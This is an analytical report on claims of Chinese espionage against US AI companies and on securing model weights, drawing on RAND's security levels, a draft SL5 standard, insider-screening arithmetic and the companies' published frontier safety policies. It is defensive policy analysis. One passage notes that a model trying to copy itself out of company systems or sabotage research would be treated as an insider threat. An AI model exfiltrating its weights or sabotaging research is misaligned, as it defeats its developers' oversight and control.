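The claim about ethnicity, which the senators repeated, comes from more than one source. But Harris and Harris concede in a footnote that public sources tend to stress Chinese nationality rather than ethnicity. They side with the former officers and add that some of President Xi Jinping's recent statements are consistent with the officers' view. The article they link to is about Xi's call for ethnic Chinese people to tell Beijing's story, which is a request for help with propaganda rather than for secrets.

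The pressure on relatives reportedly starts with small punishments, such as limits on their healthcare or careers. It can escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives or making them disappear, and physically intimidating the target in the United States. The main example is a power cut near Berkeley, when Chinese students reportedly panicked because they could not make a compulsory check-in and feared reprisals against their families. A dormitory assistant told counterintelligence staff, who told a former national security executive, who told the authors. The story is also about students, not AI employees. Mahmood cites separate reporting that Chinese spies press researchers abroad to cooperate, which gives some support to the account of the general practice.

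The most alarming claim has the weakest support. Harris and Harris attribute the phrase "severely penetrated" to one former defence official and do not explain how he reached that view. In their summary, they state as their own finding that all the leading companies are almost certainly penetrated, without mentioning the official.

They then recommend assuming that China's government knows all the American companies' algorithmic secrets and has passed them on to Chinese developers. They argue that the secrets are easy to steal, but admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which developers received them. Weak security makes a theft more likely but doesn't show that one occurred. Distillation is also some evidence against the assumption, because Chinese developers who already had all of America's methods would have less need to distil American models, although they might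 still want the models' answers as training data.

The claim about Google is more specific. The former intelligence official said China had obtained unpublished research and made it widely available to university students. If that's true, it is direct evidence of theft from one of the nine companies, but the account includes no date, university or description of the research.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that two security flaws had gone unfixed for months. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. OpenAI told TIME that the claims "appear outdated". The researcher did not say that anyone had used either flaw to steal weights.

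Perrigo adds that the authors had heard of an attack on a leading technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. The article does not identify the company, the attacker or the stolen property.

The most widely repeated claim is that foreign states regularly steal model weights. Mahmood repeated it in April 2026 but cited Gladstone, so the two count as one source.

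Grassley and Banks did not repeat the most dramatic claims available to them, which were about penetration and stolen weights. They also left out the footnote on nationality and the tribute to Chinese researchers, whom Harris and Harris call "invaluable to American tech for generations". Harris and Harris expect those researchers to keep helping America compete with China, and they consider Chinese developers serious contenders even without espionage.

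### Hacking and spying reported since

The newest evidence concerns the US government rather than AI companies. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can help them target several organisations. If the suspicion is right, a company would be unwise to assume it could keep the same hackers out. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, considers the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic well below what is needed against China, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

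Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The sentence quoted from the filing does not name a country.

The strongest reported link between Chinese intelligence and the AI industry involves the chipmaker Nvidia, which was not among the nine companies. American officials concluded that an executive at a Singapore-based data centre company was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). They had been investigating whether she was steering Nvidia chips to China, and surveillance revealed that she had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The officials have not made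 public the intelligence behind their conclusion. If they are right, the senators' questions about staff would have missed this approach, because she did not work for Nvidia.

A phishing campaign made public in October shows how easily reports can overstate the targeting of AI companies. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. The security company Proofpoint found that a China-linked group had impersonated a former White House science official and invited people to join a fake "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Those who replied got a link to a fake login page. Greig (2026) is headlined *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, but the experts who received the emails worked for universities, think tanks and law firms.

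In February, the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic manager and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on military uses of Claude. The analysts found no confirmation that any of the attacks had succeeded, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* ("Spies behind an Anthropic mask", 2026). The choice of targets suggests that the group wanted to know about export controls and military policy, not how to build a model.

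According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported in 2024 that a China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. Harris and Harris cite the same report but call the group "Diplomatic Specter". They also list a more damaging attack, in which Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to reach customers' data in the cloud. Microsoft is one of the nine companies the senators wrote to, but Harris and Harris do not say that the hackers took any AI models.

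The official warnings of 2026 don't fill the gap, because they are mainly about distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on it in September. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, which may include cases that can't be described in public.

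In its May 2025 report *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, the security firm Recorded Future judged China "almost certain" to continue using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent. That prediction is reasonable given China's past conduct in other industries, but the report doesn't identify a theft from an AI developer either.

### What the court cases prove

American prosecutors have proved that Chinese intelligence steals industrial secrets. Mahmood describes the case of Yanjun Xu, whose link to the state was clear because he was a Chinese intelligence officer. Between about 2013 and 2018, Xu ran a campaign against American and French aviation companies, recruiting insiders and coordinating hacking attempts to obtain engine designs and other secrets. A federal jury convicted him in 2021.

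No comparable case involving an American AI developer is publicly known. Ding's case was the closest until the judge threw out his espionage convictions. Mahmood wrote in April that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but prosecutors did not allege this in the indictment.

Other disputes over AI secrets are between American competitors. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential material before moving to OpenAI. Such a suit shows that a company fears losing secrets through its staff, which is relevant to the senators' first question, but it is not evidence of Chinese espionage, even if the employee is Chinese.

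The most striking insider case of 2026 also has no reported link to China. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a San Francisco office on or around 30 September. The Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and that the company dismissed him. The charge has not been proven. A company that watched only its Chinese employees, the group singled out in questions 5 and 6, would have had no reason to watch him.

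### Has China stolen a leading model's weights?

No company or government is known to have publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. In an August letter to the Treasury Secretary, Banks was still asking how difficult such a theft would be (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). That suggests he knew of no public case, though he could not have mentioned a classified one in an open letter.

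The lack of a confirmed case is limited evidence that no thefts have happened, because thefts may not come to light. Copying weights leaves the original files in place, so the company may never notice. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and did so only after an outsider's tip. A company that does notice a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and intelligence agencies may do the same to protect their sources.

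The more likely a theft would be to become public, the more the silence counts as evidence against one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China has stolen a leading model's weights. If a theft would have had a one in five chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 44%. If the chance were four in five, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

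Nobody knows how likely it is that a theft of model weights would become public. The reasons for secrecy suggest the chance is low, but American officials did talk to reporters about Nvidia and the breached agencies, and might do the same about a stolen model. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence against a theft. It isn't evidence that China has stolen weights and hidden it well, because there would be just as few reports if nothing had been stolen.

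China's denials are weak evidence too, because its government would probably make them whether or not its spies had a copy of an American model. It routinely rejects accusations of hacking, as InternetUA notes, and its commerce ministry has said that the country's AI progress owes nothing to stolen secrets.

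## How can a company keep its models from being stolen?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, ranks attackers by strength and sets out what a company would need to stop each of them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI developers and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each one. They used this to build a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

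| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security, and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for logging in; outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few copies, restricted ways of using the weights, approval by two people, regular screening of staff |
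| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks or special tamperproof devices, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

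In question 3, the senators ask whether a company can "robustly secure" its weights from Chinese attackers, but they don't say what standard it would have to meet. On this scale, a company would need SL4 to hold off a routine operation by Chinese intelligence, and SL5 if Beijing made the theft a top priority.

A company's weakest point determines its security level, since a company that keeps out every hacker could still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe. The levels are based on expert judgement, because nobody has built a company to SL4 and tested it against an intelligence agency. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels.

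### What has changed since 2024

The ranking of attackers is more out of date than the list of defences, because it assumes that a strong attack takes many skilled people, and AI has made that less true. In testimony this year, the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* described AI agents that carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, and noted that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from a small Indian security firm had broken into OpenAI using Claude. A handful of people can now attempt attacks that used to take a much larger team, though getting into a company's systems is only a first step towards stealing its weights.

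The main defensive development is an attempt to turn Security Level 5 (SL5) into detailed instructions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology says the group's participants include decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security leaders (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

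In the draft, a company keeps its most powerful models in "weight enclaves", small, heavily guarded networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves sit inside a larger network where researchers do the rest of their work. Neither the enclaves nor the larger network is connected to the internet. The rooms have no wireless devices, and shielding stops spies from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off.

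Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect research methods, training data and the models' outputs as well as the weights. They have in mind a company that is close to automating its own research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from using it internally, so it could cut the model off from the outside world, which a company that sells access to its best model couldn't do.

RAND had proposed a different solution for models on sale, a tamperproof device that stores the weights and answers prompts but cannot release the weights. Banks and internet companies already protect their most important encryption keys in similar devices, but in 2024 RAND knew of none built for AI models.

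### Guarding the weights

Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them protects against disloyal staff and hackers who take over an employee's account. At SL3, RAND recommends storing the weights in a few centrally managed places. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out, up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. The senators would have gotten clearer answers to question 4 by asking how many people were in each group.

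Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Much of the burden of restricting access falls on researchers who study how models work internally, because the popular tools for this read the weights directly. Restricting access also fails completely if someone forgets about a copy on a poorly protected server.

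**Approval by two people** stops a lone insider, or a hacker with one stolen account. RAND would require it for changes to sensitive code, and would have several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the weights. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight. This delay is the main burden on research.

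Two insiders working together can defeat this defence, as can a colleague who approves requests without reading them. At Google, the staff who scanned one another's badges were presumably being helpful. One technical safeguard in the draft standard is to split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can act alone, but a second person who trusts the first will still use their half.

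**A hardened interface** lets people use the weights without reading them. A customer sends text and gets text back, and a researcher can adjust a model by sending it corrections without seeing the weights that change. This protects against insiders and against hackers posing as them, but it is difficult to build because a function that seems harmless, such as one that returns a single weight, can reveal the whole model if someone runs it a trillion times.

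Researchers lose a lot of flexibility inside an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming there, where a researcher tries a line of code and sees the result at once. The company would have to test and approve all code before it ran on the weights. No interface can prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which are what customers pay for.

**A limit on outgoing data** works even against an undetected attacker, because copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model, or about 42 years if the model were first compressed to half its size.

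RAND also suggests up to 50 such accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, enough for the whole compressed model in ten months. That is far above the total of 1% of the weights a year that RAND gives as an example in the same passage. The two figures are consistent only for a model of 60 terabytes or more, so a company with a smaller model that copied both without checking would be less safe than it thought.

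The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND's example for SL4 is a hardware cap that limits all data leaving a protected site to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the site can serve eight people at a time.

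A limit of 400 tokens a second would be unworkable for a data centre, but RAND allows a protected site to be as small as a single machine, where the limit is less of a handicap. With sites that small, an attacker who controls 20 machines could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. The right limit therefore depends on how many machines an attacker could plausibly control at once.

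The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would take the limit further by having staff carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally need to communicate constantly. They suggest synchronising the sites once a day by physically moving drives, but call this idea speculative.

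Data limits also depend on the weights being much larger than anything the company needs to send out. The limits would fail if small models became dangerous enough to be worth stealing, and they already do little to protect research methods that fit in an email.

**Encryption during use** protects weights while a chip is running the model, whereas ordinary encryption protects them only in storage. With *confidential computing*, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area of hardware that runs only approved code. A hacker who controls the rest of the machine, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the right next step, although the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

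Chip-based protection for model weights still had gaps in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products weren't designed to withstand a physical attack on the chip. An attacker might also get weights out by combining several operations that the company had approved separately. Chips take years to design, so developers have to ask suppliers for better protection long before they need it. The protection also hampers daily research, because people can't freely run new code.

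**Logs** rarely stop a theft, but they can reveal one that is under way or has already happened, and they slow research very little. At SL4, RAND recommends that the company send them over one-way connections to a separate network, where an intruder couldn't erase them. RAND also recommends listing every normal use of the weights and investigating anything else. This is realistic for a few tightly controlled machines, but it would have been impractical for the six million file transfers that Google's software recorded each day. A patient insider can still make a theft look like normal work.

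Some companies might also plant a fake copy of the weights and wait for someone to open it. RAND includes this at SL3 but notes that many experts think such traps don't work.

Intelligence agencies often know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so a company has to assume that any one of its defences might fail. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in five chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 4% of attempts and four would let through 0.16%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account opens all four, the attacker's chance rises to one in five again.

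### Checking the people

Technical defences still leave some people with access, and question 1 is largely about how a company decides to trust them. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening less often, every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs and every 18 months for the least sensitive, but adding continuous monitoring.

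They divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a form based on the US government's security clearance questionnaire. From the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level adds interviews with employees and their referees, and employees must give notice of travel. People at the fifth level, who look after the weights, also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

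Background checks are good at finding false qualifications and criminal records, but much worse at finding a spy whom an intelligence agency has prepared for the job, because that person's record will look excellent. They also can't predict who will come under pressure later. RAND describes how an agency might persuade someone to copy one apparently unimportant file, then threaten to expose them unless they copy more.

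Because spies are rare, even an accurate screening test can flag far more innocent employees than spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and uses a test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent employees, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged would be a spy.

A company that dismissed everyone on the list would therefore ruin about 50 innocent people's careers to remove four or five spies. There is a 41% chance that the test misses at least one of the five, and the company would then have more reason to trust that person than it did before the test.

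No real test is known to be this good. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, though some seem to deter it. Colleagues also seem to miss the signs more often than not. In a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, which is a good reason to make reporting easy.

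A second test would help a lot if it relied on different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and given only to the 54 people already flagged, it would clear all, or all but one, of the innocent people and still flag about four spies. But a second background check that used the same records would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. So it makes sense to treat a flag as a reason to look at someone's file transfers or finances, not as proof of guilt.

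If only 50 people could reach the weights, the same test would have only about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging anyone, and the company could investigate each flag carefully. If the 50 were chosen at random from the 5,000, there would be about a 95% chance that none was a spy. But a spy would be trying to join them, so the company should screen people most carefully when they move into these jobs.

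These calculations don't include the effect of monitoring on staff. Researchers may resent having to report their travel and friendships, and some will prefer to work for a competitor that doesn't require it. A company that drives away good people for the sake of a weak test is worse off, particularly if they take valuable methods with them.

When someone resigns, the company can close their accounts the same day, collect their devices and search their past file transfers. This makes the handover harder but otherwise barely slows research. It would have exposed Linwei Ding at Google, but only about 19 months after his first uploads, because this kind of check doesn't begin until someone resigns. It also can't prevent former employees from sharing what they remember.

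### Can a private company hold off a determined state?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies have lost secrets, and the breaches reported this December suggest that they still do. But a company may have an easier task, because it could in principle keep its weights in a few rooms, while those agencies have thousands of staff who need to share information. The optimists still have to explain why measures meant for criminals would stop an attacker who has years to work and can exploit software flaws the company doesn't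 know about.

AI developers appear to be well short of SL5, the top security level. In a talk, *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. More recently, two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in a Financial Times report from 4 December, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). If they are right, a truthful answer to question 3 from either company would have been no.

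A company can close part of the gap with its own money and effort, but SL5 also requires some things that the government controls. A company can't check a job applicant against classified files. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin, but that doesn't give it access to the agency's files. Unless it works on a government contract, a company also can't normally buy the encryption equipment that the National Security Agency certifies for secret material, or use the government's programme for trusted chip factories.

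Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Government help would also create problems, since clearances take time and would exclude some of the researchers the companies most want to keep.

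Total safety is probably the wrong test, because a defence that only delays a theft by a year is still useful. If China's best models are about seven months behind America's, a copy that arrives a year late may be no better than what Chinese developers already have. Delay helps less against misuse, because a model's age matters little there.

### Does heavy security slow the research it protects?

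The sacrifices security requires grow steeply towards the top of RAND's scale. At SL4, RAND would give the security team a veto over decisions about products and working practices, and make preventing leaks the company's top priority. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required security review because it depends on so much outside code. The company would have to secure it at great expense or write its own.

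The objection to tighter security is that a company might lose more ground by slowing down than it would lose to thieves. Suppose security slows research by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would erase a seven-month lead. Then, counting only the race with China, the security is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by at least 17 percentage points.

That figure is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. It is too low if the thief soon falls behind again, as a thief with only the weights probably would, and too high if a stolen model could help someone carry out a serious attack, because the calculation leaves out that harm. Both sides of the debate lack the most important number, because nobody has published a good measurement of how much SL4 would slow a leading developer.

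Companies can reduce the burden by being selective, since only the most capable models need the strictest protection. RAND leaves out models whose weights the developer has published. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves. They would also start early on buildings and chips, which take years, and leave the more disruptive rules until the company needs them. The danger is that a company won't recognise in time that it needs them, or will keep putting off a decision that would mean six months of disruption.

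Automated research could make the choice easier, because a company whose AI agents run most of its experiments might need to give fewer people access to the weights. But the company would then need to monitor the agents too. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research as another insider threat, though their first draft includes no defences designed specifically for it.

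Competition discourages companies from strengthening security on their own. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes security teams at AI developers as seeking stronger protection while trying not to slow development. A company that moved to SL4 alone would bear all the expense and delay while its rivals kept their speed, even though a theft from any of them could harm the public. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, which is an argument for common requirements and for public money to help meet them. A company could have made this argument in reply to question 9, where the senators asked what help it needed.

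## What do the nine companies say about their own defences?

Anthropic has in effect publicly answered no to question 3. It wrote in a February 2026 risk report that stopping sophisticated insiders, or state attackers with new hacking methods, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Google, OpenAI and xAI have also published security commitments, but they have not answered the question directly.

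Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) twelve days before the senators wrote. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May, two days after the likely deadline for replies, but presented it as an account of how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. xAI's framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

| Company | Security promised | Attackers covered | Stated exclusions | Vetting and numbers with access | Outside checks |
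|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "ASL-3" protections, including ten listed controls | Most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies | State programmes aimed at the company; about ten groups with state-level resources; insiders who can reach systems that process weights | A second employee must approve access; no number given | Yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures |
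| Google | "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with severe attacks; SL3 or SL4 for models that transform AI research | At 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | No formal exclusion, but several exceptions | May include background and identity checks; no number given | Penetration testing, by unspecified testers |
| OpenAI | Encryption, approval by several people, logging | None named | None named | Screens employees and contractors; no number given | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification, external testing |
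| xAI | Encryption, access by role, real-time monitoring | A "Security Goal" that names insiders and state-sponsored attackers, among others | None named | Little detail on vetting; no number given | SOC 2 Type II audits |

In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company manages information security systematically. Both are evidence that the controls exist, but neither tests whether they would stop an attacker as capable as an intelligence agency from stealing the model weights.

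### Anthropic's exclusions

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own label and is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The company first used ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The exclusion for "sophisticated insiders" is broader than the term suggests, because an Anthropic footnote defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a junior researcher who is allowed to request an hour's access would count. The promise therefore excludes most of the people whom the senators wanted counted in question 4.

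RAND designed SL3 to stop disloyal employees, so by Anthropic's own account ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in that respect. Anthropic does require a second employee's approval, which makes theft harder for an insider acting alone, but the company does not promise that this will be enough.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened it to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, a change that Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. This narrowed the company's promise in the same month that ASL-3 first took effect and the company had to start keeping that promise.

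Anthropic's ten controls include limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems, allowing only approved software on staff computers and making people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. The company also rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen login to send them from elsewhere. In October 2024 it described plans, which it called non-binding, to plant fake model weights as traps and sweep its premises for listening devices. Neither is among the ten "notable" controls, so it is unclear whether Anthropic went ahead with them.

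Anthropic kept the same exclusions in August 2026 and added that no leading developer could yet meet the higher standard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report. The company also redacted caveats about six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weak points from thieves, but the redactions also stop customers and senators from judging how well the controls work.

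The company expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is using more data centres from suppliers whose security varies and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It also expects thieves to want the weights more as it closes off other ways of copying a model, such as distillation. If that's right, preventing distillation would make it more urgent to protect the weights better.

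Anthropic gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of what the main model writes between steps of a task. It tested these measures by training other models on transcripts of real use. The measures clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the measures "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to evade them.

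### What Anthropic would do next

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for stronger models that could automate AI research or replace the few experts able to develop new chemical and biological weapons. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

Before February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company now argues some of those commitments make sense only if others match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The worry is reasonable, given how much SL4 could slow a company down. But the change leaves Anthropic's protection against Chinese intelligence partly dependent on what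 OpenAI and Google decide to do.

Anthropic gives the firmest dates, in a roadmap it updated in October. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to make most of a long list of improvements to its internal systems.

These are goals rather than firm commitments, and the second may come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Stolen weights would then be far more valuable, but the main work of strengthening its systems could still be months from finished.

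Anthropic has also experimented with isolated networks, which are central to the draft SL5 standard. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff, though it had not focused on the accompanying physical security. Publishing those measurements would help settle whether heavy security is worth the lost research.

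The weights most worth stealing may belong to a model that customers can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a stronger system, Model 2, in August and said it had no current plans to release it externally. The senators' April questions left out undisclosed models, and Model 2 was one until August.

### Google's case for a lower standard

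Google's promises are easier to compare with RAND's scale because Google uses it. For models that could help people carry out severe cyberattacks or attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, it recommends Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the SL2 baseline. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, points out that the higher standard was new in April.

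Google comes closest to answering question 3 when it discusses hacking. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but argues that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation because automated defences and other adaptations could limit the damage after a theft. Google therefore defends level 2+ for this kind of model without claiming that it would stop China.

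That argument depends on defenders knowing they need to adapt, and they might not know if the theft stayed secret. Google's reasoning works better for biological weapons. Google expects a model to help less capable groups most there, and those groups are unlikely to be able to steal the weights themselves.

Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends SL4 for one that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. Like Anthropic, it says the whole field has to adopt SL4.

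Google can accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. If every developer had weak security, each could use the others to justify its own. Google can also publish a model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. But it says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

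Its measures for level 2+ may include background checks for people with sensitive access and a team dedicated to insider risk. The team probably matters more than the checks, because Linwei Ding started copying files about three years after Google hired him, and even a perfect check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI describes its controls but does not say which attackers they are meant to stop. It encrypts weights in storage and while moving them between machines, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It restricts outgoing connections by default where models run, and looks for unusual activity by staff. It also says it screens contractors as well as employees, which the senators did not ask about directly.

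OpenAI does not mention encryption during use, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured as the next step. But it describes its list as incomplete, so it may use the technology without saying so. More importantly, the same list could describe a company at SL2 or one well on its way to SL4. The two would differ in details such as how many people can approve a copy and how much data can leave before someone notices.

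OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. It requires security controls for models with "High" capabilities in areas such as hacking. For "Critical" models, OpenAI promised safeguards even during development but had not yet specified them, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

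xAI makes the broadest promise and gives the least detail. It says it will maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to stop, including state-sponsored ones, and will review the goal at least once a year. It does not say how determined a state it expects to hold off. A company could honestly list state-sponsored attackers in such a document while being able to stop only the clumsiest of them.

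xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Following it would be a sensible start, but would not show that xAI could resist a leading intelligence agency. The company also promises to guard against distillation through large-scale copying of its models' reasoning.

### The other five companies

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety policies. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared them with other developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that each policy commits the developer to protecting its models' weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as the models become more dangerous. The senators can't tell from this commitment whether the three companies' current defences would stop China.

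METR does not list a policy from Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, though either start-up may have described its security elsewhere. A company with few staff may find it easier than Amazon would to limit access to its weights, but it would have more trouble paying for the security team of about 100 people that RAND recommends at SL4.

Several of the nine companies, including Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma), publish the weights of some of their models. xAI plans to do the same with its Grok models, according to *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. For these companies, question 3 matters only for the models whose weights they keep private, and for the methods and training data behind all their models.

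The companies also depend on one another's security. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*, it has also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus data centres, which were built to train xAI's models. So even a complete account of how Anthropic vets its staff would leave out many of the people who look after machines that run Claude.

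This arrangement also complicates Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies. A blog post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the promise must cover spies working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably can't keep it. Anthropic might reply that anyone who can reach the machines is an insider, and so is excluded from the promise. Its definition is loose enough to allow this, but most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and contractors. Anthropic could resolve the dispute by saying which meaning it intends.

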